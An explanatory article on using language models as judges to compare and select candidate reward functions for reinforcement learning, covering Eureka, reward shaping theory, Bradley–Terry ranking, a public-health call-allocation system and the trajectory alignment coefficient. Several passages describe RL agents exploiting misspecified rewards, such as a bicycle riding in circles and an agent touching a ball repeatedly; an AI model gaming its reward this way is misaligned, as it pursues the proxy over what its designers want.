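# Using language models to compare candidate reward functions in pairs

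## What it means for one reward function to be better than another

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. At each step the agent observes the current state, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The reward function is the rule that produces this number. The agent's policy is the rule it has learned for choosing actions based on the state, and a trajectory is a recorded sequence of states and actions from one run of a policy. Training adjusts the policy to increase the discounted return, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones.

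In robotics and games, a reward function is usually a short program. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) gives an example for a robot hand that has to turn an object: 0.5 times a term for correct rotation, plus 0.3 times a term for keeping the fingertips close, minus 0.2 times a penalty for spinning too fast. Every term and weight is a guess about what will make the hand learn. In a survey cited in the paper, 92% of the researchers and practitioners polled said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the resulting rewards were sub-optimal.

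Language models can make these guesses too. The Eureka system, which used GPT-4 to write the code, produced rewards that outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. But a model can write dozens of candidates for one task, and something has to choose among them. A growing body of work gives the choice to a judge, often a language model or a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text). The judge is often shown two candidates and asked which is better. What counts as a correct answer is less obvious than it looks.

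### The design loop

Most systems of this kind propose some rewards, train a policy on each, evaluate the policies, revise the reward and repeat. In Eureka, the language model receives a description of the task and the environment's source code, and writes 16 reward functions independently of one another. The system trains a policy on each and scores the policy. It then adds the best reward to the prompt, along with a text summary of how each of that reward's components changed during training, and the model writes 16 new variants. Each search runs for five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per environment.

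*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which introduces the BIRD benchmark for comparing such systems, describes one round of Eureka in detail. The task was to make a simulated robot arm press a button. The language model wrote eight reward functions, and all eight passed the checks for working code. Each was then used to train a policy for a million steps with the same standard learning algorithm. The best policy pressed the button in 89% of attempts and the worst in none. Eureka kept the best reward function and gave the model the training history of its components (for reaching, pressing and centring), which the model used to write a revision.

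This is a single round on a single task, chosen to illustrate the loop, so the gap between 89% and 0% is not an estimate of the usual spread. The gap also depends on the learner. BIRD uses a deliberately modest one on tasks like this, because a stronger learner solves several of them under almost any reasonable reward. Still, where gaps this large occur, the quality of the whole search depends on the selection step, and checking that the code runs does not help with that selection.

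### The reward design problem

The loop is an attempt to solve a problem with a precise statement:

$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions under consideration, and $\mathcal{A}_M(R)$ is the policy that a learning algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ produces when it trains on reward $R$ in environment $M$. The fitness measure $F$ is a trusted score of how well a policy does the task. In the button-press run, $F$ is the rate of successful presses. The expectation is needed because training is random, so two runs on the same reward can produce different policies.

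The formula includes the learning algorithm, so which reward is best depends on the learner and the amount of training. Ma and colleagues note in *Eureka* that the same reward can perform very differently under the same algorithm when the algorithm's settings change. A claim that reward A is better than reward B is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the algorithm, its settings and the amount of training.

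The separation of reward from fitness goes back to *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009), whose first experiment shows how much the two can differ. An agent lives for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gains one point of fitness for every step on which it is not hungry. Drinking earns no fitness directly, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning values to the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and measured the fitness agents accumulated under each.

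The obvious reward, a positive number whenever the agent is not hungry and zero otherwise, did very poorly. The best reward in the set also penalised thirst, giving −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry. Every reward that outperformed the best one that ignored thirst had some such penalty, and performance peaked when the two values differed by 0.04. Some other rewards made relieving thirst so attractive that the agent drank and seldom ate. A designer who picked the candidate that most resembled the fitness measure would have rejected the best one. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, accordingly treat the choice of the agent's reward as a separate optimisation problem, in which the reward is tuned to serve the designer's goals.

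All this assumes that $F$ exists and that the search can use it, which is often not the case. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), which describes designing rewards for a racing game, gives two reasons. First, success may be too vague or too complex to define as a number. Most people can recognise a driver who wins races while showing good sportsmanship, but writing a score for this is about as hard as writing the reward. Second, the measure may exist but be too expensive to use inside a search, as when it consists of expert opinion. People can compare the trained agents themselves, but the work grows with the number of candidates, which defeats much of the purpose of an automated search. This is why there is interest in using a language model as the judge. The model replaces $F$, while the agent still trains on ordinary reward code.

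### Better aligned, or easier to learn from

One reward function can be better than another because an agent that maximised it perfectly would come closer to doing what the designer wants. It can also be better because it is easier to learn from, so that a real agent makes progress with limited training. A reward of 1 for finishing the task and 0 for everything else is about as well aligned as a reward can be, but in robotics it is often useless, because an agent that acts at random never finishes the task and so never receives the 1.

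The usual remedy is shaping, which means adding bonuses for progress, but carelessly chosen bonuses change the task. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a football-playing agent with a bonus for touching the ball, which may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, describes a bicycle that moves left or right along a row of positions towards a goal with a reward of 100. Each move gives −1, and the designer adds 3 for every move to the right to speed up learning. Moving right then gives +2 and moving left gives −1, so each round trip earns 1. Without discounting, going back and forth forever earns more than the 100 at the goal. The slides also quote a 1998 experiment with a similar result, in which a simulated bicycle with a bonus for driving towards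 its goal, and no penalty for driving away, rode in circles around the starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell found the repair in the 1999 paper that Klassen was presenting, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and let the bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ be

$$F_\Phi(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The subscript distinguishes this bonus from the fitness measure $F$. For the bicycle, potentials that rise by 3 per position give +3 for a move right and −3 for a move left, so a round trip still has a total reward of −2, as it did before shaping. In general, the intermediate potentials cancel along any trajectory. Over $T$ steps the discounted sum of the bonuses is $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$, and if terminal states have potential zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which the agent's actions cannot change. Shaping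 therefore changes every policy's return from a given start by the same amount and preserves the ranking of policies, including which is best. Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that any other form of bonus can lead to a suboptimal policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

So infinitely many reward functions can rank policies identically and still differ in how they train an agent. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved why for a common class of algorithms, those that keep a running estimate, the Q-value, of the return from each action in each state. For these algorithms, adding a potential-based bonus has the same effect on learning as leaving the reward alone and adding $\Phi(s)$ to the initial Q-values. If the initial values are too low, the time an agent needs to find a goal even once may grow exponentially with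 the number of states and actions, while optimistic values keep it polynomial, at least in environments without randomness.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect by shifting a fixed potential by a constant, $b/(\gamma - 1)$, everywhere except in terminal states. The shift adds $b$ to the reward of each ordinary step and a compensating amount to the last one. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $b = 1$, the agent collects 1 extra on each ordinary step and 100 extra on the step that ends the episode. The discounted total of these extras is 100 however long the episode lasts, so in theory the shift doesn't change how policies rank.

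In practice, the choice of shift made a large difference to learning. On a grid where the agent had to walk from one corner to the opposite one and earned 1 on arrival, Müller and Kudenko tried three starting values for the Q-values. For each starting value, only one of the shifts they tested, the one their theory predicted, led to the optimal policy within 250,000 training steps. With the others, performance did not improve. In Mountain Car, a standard test in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, two of the shifts produced policies that solved the task reliably. In Cart Pole, where the agent must keep a pole upright for as long as possible, shifts of zero or below sped up learning, while positive shifts kept performance close to zero. The 100 points at the end of the episode are a likely cause, since a Cart Pole episode normally ends when the pole falls, and an agent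 that has only just begun to learn gets a large reward for dropping it.

The theorem rules out failures like the circling bicycle, but it doesn't guarantee faster learning. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise notes that invariance results show a bonus is safe, while theory only partly answers whether it helps. This fits BIRD's finding that a candidate's closeness to the reference reward (the hand-written one that comes with a test environment) hardly predicted how well the candidate's policy scored.

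### What a judge can be shown

A judge who compares two reward functions has to look at something, and there are roughly four kinds of evidence.

- The reward code itself. This costs no training. A careful reader can spot a missing term, or a loop like the bicycle's. What a learner will make of the code is much harder to read off, and few readers would see a disaster coming in a constant shift of the potential. RF-Agent, one of the systems in BIRD, has a language model rate each design, and uses the rating only to steer where the search looks next.
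- Trajectories, as lists of positions, speeds and actions. These are exact, and long, and the judge has to reconstruct the behaviour from the numbers.
- Video, or still frames from it. The system RDA shows a vision-language model frames taken at even intervals from a run and asks how far the agent completed the task. That works for a pressed button. Contact force and exact speed are hard to see in a picture, for people as well as models.
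- Summary statistics of the trained policy, such as success rates or the course of each reward component during training. They are compact and easy to compare, but they leave out the manner in which the agent did the task, which may be what the designer cared about.

Systems also mix these. In the Gran Turismo work the judge receives both trajectory data and video for each of the two agents.

The kind of evidence determines which sense of "better" a comparison can measure. Reading the code before any training mainly gives evidence about alignment, as does testing whether a candidate assigns higher reward to good trajectories than to bad ones. Evidence from a trained policy reflects both alignment and ease of learning. If candidate A's policy knocks the cup over and B's picks it up, A may reward the wrong thing, or it may reward the right thing but need twice as many training steps, and the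 judge can't tell which from the outcome. This doesn't matter to someone who wants a working policy at the end of a fixed training budget, which is the goal of the reward design problem. It does matter when the winning reward is then used for a longer run or with a different learner, because the ranking may no longer hold.

### From comparisons to a ranking

Suppose the judge has compared the candidates in pairs. Eight candidates make 28 pairs, sixteen make 120. The standard way to turn the verdicts into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952, and the Gran Turismo system uses it to pick the winner of each round. Every candidate $i$ has a score $s_i$, and the probability that $i$ wins against $j$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

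$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

Two candidates with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A candidate that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed verdicts most probable. The formula uses only the gaps between scores, so adding a constant to all of them changes nothing, and a high score means only that a candidate is ahead of the others. If all eight button-press policies had failed, the fit would still have produced a favourite.

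Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero shows that, at the best fit, each candidate's expected number of wins under the model equals its actual number. Suppose a judge compares each pair of four candidates once, with these results: A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D, and D beats A. A and B have two wins each, and C and D have one each. By symmetry, A and B share a score $s$, and C and D share another, which can be set to 0. A's expected number of wins is $\tfrac{1}{2}$ against B plus $p$ against each of C and D, where $p = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$. So $\tfrac{1}{2} + 2p = 2$, which gives $p = \tfrac{3}{4}$ and $s = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$. The condition for C also holds, since $\tfrac{1}{2} + 2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{4} = 1$. A and B get the same score even though the judge preferred A to B, because the fitted scores depend only on each candidate's total wins.

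As in the example, ranking by fitted score always gives the same order as ranking by number of wins when the judge has compared every pair exactly once. If $i$ has a higher score than $k$, the model gives $i$ a better chance than $k$ of beating every third candidate, and a better than even chance of beating $k$. So $i$ has more expected wins than $k$ and, by the condition above, more actual wins. Counting wins is therefore enough in a full single round. The model becomes useful when the judge has skipped some pairs or repeated others, because a win over a strong candidate then counts for more than a win over a weak one, and a simple count of wins doesn't reflect that.

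The plain fit fails when a candidate wins or loses all its comparisons. For a candidate that won them all, the expected number of wins would have to equal the number of matches, so each winning probability would have to be exactly 1, which no finite score achieves. The fit pushes that candidate's score up without limit, and likewise pushes the score of a candidate with no wins down without limit. In a full round, a judge that never contradicts itself always produces one candidate of each kind, so the plain fit fails whenever the verdicts are fully consistent. The four-candidate example has finite scores only because D's win over A closes a cycle, a set of verdicts that contradict each other.

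Regularising fixes this, for instance by subtracting a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i s_i^2$ from the log-likelihood, which pulls all scores towards zero. Suppose A beats B and C, and B beats C. With $\lambda = 1$ the fitted scores are about 0.59, 0 and −0.59, and the model gives A a 64% chance against B and 77% against C. The penalty preserves the order by wins, but a smaller $\lambda$ would give larger gaps from the same three verdicts. A figure like 64% therefore depends as much on the choice of penalty as on the judge's verdicts.

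## A language model chooses rewards for a public-health programme

ARMMAN, a non-profit in India, sends weekly automated voice messages with health advice to pregnant women and new mothers. Many of them stop listening. A phone call from a health worker can bring some of them back, but there are far more women than the workers can call, so ARMMAN uses a planning algorithm to choose who gets a call. In real deployments, such algorithms have reduced the drop in listening by about 30%. The algorithm works from a reward function, and a fixed one is a poor fit when priorities change, for instance when the programme moves to a new region. In *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks in Public Health*, Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a language model write new reward functions on request and choose between them two at a time, without a fitness measure.

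### How a reward function allocates phone calls

The planning problem is a restless multi-armed bandit. Each woman is an "arm" that is either engaged, meaning she listened to more than 30 seconds of the message, or not engaged. The bandit is "restless" because her state can change every week whether or not anyone calls her. A call improves her chances of being engaged. The default reward for every woman is 1 for each week she is engaged and 0 for each week she is not.

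Computing the best allocation exactly is intractable, so planners often use an approximation called the Whittle index. A woman's index is the extra reward the planner would have to receive for not calling her to make calling and not calling equally valuable. It is near zero if a call would hardly change how much she listens. Each week the planner calls the women with the highest indices. Doubling the reward for a woman's engaged weeks also doubles her index, so changing a weight in the reward code can change her rank.

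Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, give two rewards that a model might write for the request "prioritise people with A=0 and prioritise people with B=1", where A and B are yes-or-no features and $s$ is 1 in an engaged week:

$$R'(s) = s\,(1-A)\,B \qquad\qquad R''(s) = s\,(1-A) + s\,B$$

The product gives 1 for an engaged week by someone in both groups and 0 for anyone else. The sum gives 2 for someone in both groups, 1 for someone in only one and 0 for someone in neither.

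Suppose there is one call to make. Under the default reward, Asha, who is in both groups, has an index of 0.2. Bina, who is only in the first group, has 0.5, and Chitra, who is in neither, has 0.9, so Chitra gets the call. The sum and the product are both reasonable readings of "and". Under the sum, the indices become 0.4, 0.5 and 0, so Bina gets the call. Under the product, they become 0.2, 0 and 0, so Asha gets it.

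### The Decision-Language Model

To start a search in DLM, Behari and colleagues' system, the user types one sentence, such as a request to focus slightly on Hindi speakers while still giving everyone some priority. The language model, Google's Gemini Pro, receives this sentence and a list of the available features, such as age band, income bracket, education and who owns the phone.

1. The model writes two candidates, each a single line of Python.
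2. The system trains a calling policy on each candidate in simulation.
3. It runs both policies and works out what share of all engaged weeks came from each age band, income bracket and so on.
4. The model receives the request, the code of both candidates and both sets of shares, and replies with the number of the better candidate.
5. The winner goes into the prompt for a second round with two new candidates.

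In step 4, the model compares two candidate rewards, and Behari and colleagues print some of its choices. One request was to focus slightly on the oldest women. The first candidate gave extra weight to everyone aged 31 or over, and the second to everyone aged 41 or over. Women aged 51 to 60, the oldest group, accounted for 28.2% of engaged weeks under the first and 31.7% under the second. The model chose the second, as most people would.

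A vaguer request was to prioritise women who might be hard to reach for technical reasons. Behari and colleagues took this to mean women whose phone belongs to their husband or family, but they did not tell the model this. One candidate gave extra weight to such women if they were aged 31 to 50. The other gave the most weight to women under 31, less to Gujarati speakers and least to women with a family-owned phone. The model chose the second, which the researchers consider a poor choice.

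The simulated outcomes, however, were nearly the same for the two candidates. Women without their own phone accounted for 65.3% of engaged weeks under the first candidate and 66.2% under the second. No engaged weeks came from Gujarati speakers in either simulation, so the shares showed no effect from the stray language term, although it could redirect many calls in another region. Shares are also limited as evidence because a group's share rises when everyone else listens less.

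Behari and colleagues tested DLM on 16 requests in a simulation built from anonymised records of 7,668 women. For each request, they wrote a reference reward and used it to score the final policy. A score of 0 matches calling women at random, and 1 matches a policy trained on the reference reward. The default reward averaged 0.57, the model's first attempt 0.85 and the full loop 0.92. (The paper's main text gives the last two averages as 0.87 and 0.93, slightly higher than its per-request scores imply.) The loop brought a statistically significant gain on eight requests, and the score fell on four.

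It is hard to say how much of that gain came from the comparisons, because the full loop adds both a selection step and a second round of writing, and the experiment doesn't separate them. The reference rewards are also easy to match. Each gives 0.1 for any engaged week and a further 2 if the woman is in the target group, and the sample prompt in the paper contains a worked example with exactly these weights. A model could reproduce the reference reward by copying the example and naming the right group. The weights are also an odd fit for the requests, which ask for a slight preference, since an engaged week earns 21 times as much for a woman in the target group (2.1 against 0.1).

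The paper also gives a theoretical argument that a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, can search efficiently for good weights. The proof assumes that the model judges outcomes reliably, meaning that its valuation of them never falls when the weights move closer to the right ones.

### Requests with two parts

Verma and colleagues, who share an author with the DLM paper, studied requests with two clauses, such as "prioritise agents with old age and agents with low education". They used a modified DLM in which the model chose the best of four candidate reward functions in each of five rounds. The planner used the Whittle index instead of a trained network. They plotted the candidates by how much each helped the two groups.

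They found two faults in the model's choices. Sometimes it picked a candidate that strongly favoured one group. In many other cases it picked a candidate that was worse for both groups than another available one, which could even leave one group worse off than under the default reward. The second fault is a mistake under any view of fairness. The first may not be, since someone has to decide how to divide the calls, but here the model decided and the user had no control over it.

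Single-clause requests also had side effects. When Verma and colleagues asked DLM to prioritise people with low incomes, the reward function it chose raised that group's engagement but lowered engagement among highly educated people, whom the request hadn't mentioned.

Some of the prompts printed in the paper also give the judge little basis for choosing. In one, the two candidates differ only in whether the code joins two conditions with "and" or multiplies them, and their simulated outcomes are identical to the last decimal. The prompt didn't allow a tie, and the model answered that the second was better.

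### Scoring each clause and choosing a welfare function

In Verma and colleagues' alternative, the Social Choice Language Model, the language model still writes the candidate reward functions but no longer makes the final choice. A scorer first gives every candidate a separate score for each clause of the request. A welfare function, which the user picks in advance, then combines each candidate's scores into one number, and the candidate with the highest number is chosen. The method draws on social choice theory, which studies how to combine voters' conflicting preferences, and treats the clauses as voters and the reward functions as the options they vote on.

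The welfare functions belong to one family. For positive scores $s_1, \dots, s_\ell$,

$$f_p(s) = \Big(\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{i=1}^{\ell} s_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$ this is the average, which selects the same candidate as the sum. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which selects the same candidate as the product, and as $p$ goes to minus infinity it becomes the minimum. The lower $p$ is, the more the result depends on the worst-scoring clause.

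This example uses three invented candidate reward functions for the request "prioritise low-income women and older women". Each score is a group's engagement under a candidate divided by its engagement under the default reward, so 1 means no change.

| Candidate | Low-income | Older | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2.00 | 0.60 | **2.60** | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| Y | 1.60 | 0.90 | 2.50 | **1.44** | 0.90 |
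| Z | 1.15 | 1.20 | 2.35 | 1.38 | **1.15** |

Maximizing the sum selects X, which doubles engagement among low-income women but cuts it by 40% among older women. Maximizing the minimum selects Z, the only candidate that helps both groups. Maximizing the product selects Y. Compared with Z, Y lowers older women's score by a quarter but raises low-income women's score by 39%, more than the 33% needed to keep the product the same.

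None of the three candidates is better than another for both groups. If each clause counted as one vote on every pair, every pair would tie 1–1, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the votes would give all three the same score. Choosing among them requires knowing how much each group gains or loses, which a verdict of "better" does not include.

When a rule uses the amounts of the scores, its choice can depend on their units. If the scorer had recorded the older women's scores on a scale twice as large, the sum would select Z and the minimum would select Y. The product would still select Y, because doubling those scores doubles every product.

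Verma and colleagues built two scorers. The simulator scorer first runs DLM on each clause alone, which gives one reward function per clause. It then simulates each candidate's policy and measures how much of each clause's reward the policy collects, relative to the default policy. This scorer still relies on the language model's judgement, but only for single-clause requests, where the model doesn't have to weigh one group against another. The other scorer is a language model that is given a candidate's code, its simulated outcomes and one clause, and rates the match from 1 to 5. This needs less computation, but the scale is coarse. The ratings for two clauses can add up to only nine different totals, so any pool of 20 candidates must contain ties.

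### What the experiments found

The main experiment used 12 two-clause requests about age, income and education. Each simulation covered 2,100 women over 12 weeks, with 210 calls a week. The women's features and their behaviour without calls came from ARMMAN's data. The effect of a call was largely synthetic, because the real data contained too few calls to estimate it well. Verma and colleagues ran every request on 15 simulations and compared the two target groups' engagement with their engagement under the default reward. They took "low" and "high" to mean the lowest and highest bands of a feature.

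| Who selects | Welfare function | Sum of the two groups' changes (%) | Smaller of the two changes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model directly (DLM) | none | +6.2 | −5.3 |
| Simulator scorer | sum | +21.5 | +2.2 |
| Simulator scorer | product | +20.6 | +2.1 |
| Simulator scorer | minimum | +11.5 | +2.1 |
| Language-model scorer | sum | +8.7 | −6.5 |
| Language-model scorer | product | −0.7 | −9.9 |
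| Language-model scorer | minimum | +8.2 | −1.6 |

The simulator scorer did much better than DLM with every welfare function. Part of its advantage may come from selecting from all 20 candidates, while DLM returns its choice from the last round. On average, choosing by the minimum didn't raise the smaller change above what the sum achieved, though in some cases it selected more balanced rewards.

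The language-model scorer is less convincing. Verma and colleagues write that it beats DLM and their other baselines, and in a fully synthetic version of the experiment it clearly beat DLM (+14.3 against +3.9 when both scorer and evaluation used the sum). On the ARMMAN data, its best result, +8.7, is only 2.5 points above DLM's, with standard errors of 1.3 and 1.6. When it used the product, it did worse than DLM on both measures. Adding advice to DLM's selection prompt on how to read the outcomes made little difference on these data. So replacing the model's overall opinion with simulated measurements helped most, and asking the model for ratings clause by clause helped much less.

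All these gains depend on defining "low" and "high" narrowly. When Verma and colleagues counted the three lowest or highest bands, the summed change on the ARMMAN data was negative for every method. It ranged from −0.4% for the simulator scorer with the minimum to below −10% for the weakest methods, with DLM at −8.7%. Prioritising a few people had reduced engagement in the broader groups around them.

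A further test added a clause asking for as little change as possible in features the request didn't mention. Verma and colleagues measured this change with the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how much engagement would have to move between bands, and how far, to restore the original distribution. Adding the clause to DLM's prompt reduced the distance only from 0.30 to 0.28, and the target groups' average gain of 6.8% disappeared. With the clause as an extra score in the Social Choice Language Model, the distance fell from 0.32 to 0.10 and the gain rose from 13.1% to 15.4%.

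### A guarantee for noisy scores

A scorer makes mistakes, and Verma and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. Suppose every score is off by at most a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, so that the noisy score $\tilde s$ lies between $\alpha s$ and $s/\alpha$. Let $R^*$ be the candidate with the highest true welfare and $\tilde R$ the one selected from the noisy scores. Then

$$f(s(\tilde R)) \;\ge\; \alpha f(\tilde s(\tilde R)) \;\ge\; \alpha f(\tilde s(R^*)) \;\ge\; \alpha^2 f(s(R^*))$$

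The middle step holds because $\tilde R$ has the highest noisy welfare. The outer two steps follow from the limit on the errors, since raising scores never lowers any of these welfare functions and multiplying all scores by a constant multiplies the welfare by the same constant. The selected candidate's welfare is therefore at most a fraction $1 - \alpha^2$ below the best available welfare.

With $\alpha = 0.9$ the loss is at most 19%. In the example above, the minimum would still be certain to select Z, because 81% of 1.15 is 0.93 and both other candidates score below that. The sum could select any of the three. The guarantee weakens quickly as the errors grow, and $\alpha$ has to cover the worst error among all candidates and clauses. If a language model gives a single candidate a 4 when the correct score is 2, $\alpha$ is at most 0.5 and the bound allows a loss of 75%. The proof also requires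 positive scores. Percentage changes can be negative, and two negative scores have a positive product, so such scores have to be rescaled before they are multiplied.

### Letting the model write the measure

Both 2024 systems used Gemini Pro, a model from 2023, so the poor choices are evidence about that model, and newer ones may choose better. Behari and colleagues found no significant improvement when Gemini Pro reasoned step by step. Both studies took place entirely in simulation.

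*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) describes LEARN-Opt, a later system that builds on Eureka but has the language model write the fitness measure. From a plain-language description of the system and the task, the model proposes a numerical measure of success, turns it into code and writes a second function that ranks candidates by it. LEARN-Opt repeats this process to produce three "analysers". In each round, every analyser ranks the eight trained policies using their recorded data and votes for its top-ranked policy, and the majority vote decides. Each analyser applies the same code to every candidate, so the language model's judgement enters only when it writes that code, and it never compares two candidates itself.

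To choose the number of analysers, Cardenoso and Caarls took 150 sets of results from three robot tasks and checked how often the vote agreed with a measure they had defined themselves. Agreement rose with the number of analysers up to three and then levelled off. It fell when each analyser used more measures.

They then ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times each on five simulated control tasks, using the small model GPT-4.1 nano. Only Eureka had the human-defined measures to guide its search. One task was to make a four-legged robot run as fast as possible. When they retrained policies with new random seeds, the best LEARN-Opt reward gave a mean speed of 8.07, against 7.82 for Eureka's best and 7.04 for the hand-written reward. The average over the ten runs was much lower, at 5.30 for LEARN-Opt and 5.55 for Eureka. LEARN-Opt did far better than Eureka on a drawer-opening task, but Cardenoso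 and Caarls attribute Eureka's failure there to missing information in the source code it was given, so that result is weak evidence about the judging.

A more direct test kept LEARN-Opt's search and replaced only the model-written measures with human-defined ones. The running robot's average speed rose from 5.30 to 7.01, about the same as with the hand-written reward. A quadcopter that had to hover near a target ended up 0.46 from it on average instead of 0.75. The replacement made little difference on the other three tasks. Running the system ten times and keeping the best result makes up for much of what a typical run loses by using the model's measures, but Cardenoso and Caarls used the human-defined measures to identify the best run.

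## Ranking reward functions before any policy is trained

A single Eureka search trains 80 policies, 16 in each of five rounds. DLM and LEARN-Opt also train a policy on every candidate before comparing any. Testing the candidates on trajectories that already exist takes less compute. A reward function is a program, so it can run on a recorded trajectory and return the total reward the trajectory would have earned. If a judge has said which of two recorded trajectories is better, a good candidate should give that one the higher total.

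Having the judge compare trajectories instead of reward functions also saves work. Comparing every pair among 16 candidate reward functions takes 120 verdicts, and the next 16 candidates need 120 more. Verdicts about trajectories don't involve any candidate, so the same set can test every reward function that a language model writes for the task.

### The trajectory alignment coefficient

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned this test into a single number, the trajectory alignment coefficient. A judge compares pairs of trajectories, and the reward function orders the same pairs by their discounted return. A pair is concordant if the judge and the reward function favour the same trajectory, and discordant if they favour opposite ones. The coefficient is

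$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

where $P$ is the number of concordant pairs, $Q$ the number of discordant pairs, $X_0$ the number that only the reward function ties and $Y_0$ the number that only the judge ties. The formula is Kendall's tau-b, a 1945 statistic for the agreement between two rankings. It gives 1 for complete agreement and −1 for a complete reversal.

Suppose a judge has compared ten pairs, and a candidate orders eight of them correctly and two wrongly, with no ties. Then $\sigma = (8-2)/\sqrt{10 \cdot 10} = 0.6$. Without ties, the coefficient is the agreement rate $a$ rescaled to $2a - 1$, so an agreement rate of 80% gives $2 \cdot 0.8 - 1 = 0.6$.

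Ties complicate this. If the candidate had tied the last two pairs instead of getting them wrong, the coefficient would be $8/\sqrt{8 \cdot 10} \approx 0.89$. But a sparse reward can tie many pairs. Suppose a reward gives 1 for finishing the task and 0 otherwise, and four of the ten pairs compare a finished run with an unfinished one. The other six pairs each contain two unfinished runs, which the reward ties but the judge can still tell apart. If the judge prefers the finished run in all four, the coefficient is $4/\sqrt{4 \cdot 10} \approx 0.63$, about the same as for the candidate that gets two pairs wrong, even though this reward never contradicts the judge. If none of the recorded runs finishes, the reward ties every pair and the formula gives 0/0.

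The coefficient can also compare probability distributions over trajectories. In an example from the paper, a reward function for a self-driving car gives a total of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. It ranks these three outcomes as a person would. A fourth option is a driver who arrives safely 90% of the time and crashes the other 10%. The expected return is $0.9 \cdot 10 - 0.1 \cdot 50 = 4$, so the reward function ranks this driver above a parked car, and most people would not. Five of the six pairs are concordant and one is discordant, so the coefficient is 0.67. With only the three single trajectories, it would have been 1. The crash penalty must be more than 90 for the reward function to rank the parked car above this driver.

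Muslimani and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping doesn't change the coefficient as long as the two sides of each pair have the same distribution of starting states. Shaping doesn't change the ranking of policies for the same reason. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant doesn't change the coefficient either.

These properties give equivalent rewards the same score, but they also mean that the coefficient measures only alignment. On completed episodes with a common starting state, all of Müller and Kudenko's shifted rewards would score the same, although agents learned with some and got stuck with others.

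### Choosing between two rewards with and without help

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the number helps people by asking 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between two reward functions at a time. The task was a four-by-four version of the grid on which Singh and colleagues' agent looks for food and water. Fitness was again the count of steps on which the agent was not hungry, and each reward function consisted of four numbers.

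Participants first saw 12 trajectories, with video clips, in the order a "domain expert" preferred. They then picked which of two reward functions best matched the expert's preferences. Each participant worked under three conditions: with only the two reward functions, with each function's coefficient as well, and with the coefficients plus a plot of how each function ranked the trajectories. A choice counted as correct if the chosen function trained fitter policies than the other, averaged over three learning algorithms and many settings of each.

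| What the participants saw | Share of correct choices | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| The two reward functions | 0.65 | 3.19 |
| With coefficients | 0.93 | 1.96 |
| With coefficients and plot | 0.95 | 1.83 |

Both improvements in accuracy were statistically significant. Participants also took about half as long with the coefficient, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The comparison also excludes the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories. Without help, three of the 11 participants made no mistakes and more than half did no better than chance.

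Two features of the design made the coefficient look good. First, the "expert" was the fitness measure itself, so the verdicts used to compute the coefficient had no errors and came from the same measure that decided which choice was correct. Second, the two rewards in most pairs were far apart in quality. In 11 of the 12 pairs, one reward trained policies that avoided hunger for about 30 to 52 of the 200 steps in an episode, while the other trained policies that avoided it for fewer than two. The study shows that the coefficient helps people spot a reward function that fails, but it provides little evidence that the coefficient helps them tell a good one from a slightly better one.

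The 65% also shows how little people can tell from reading a reward function. In one pair, policies trained on (−5, 0, 3.25, 5) averaged 31.6 steps without hunger, while policies trained on (−5, 1.5, 3.25, 5) averaged 1.2. The number that differs is probably the reward for being hungry but not thirsty. If so, an agent under the second reward function can collect 1.5 on most steps by staying beside the water and never looking for food.

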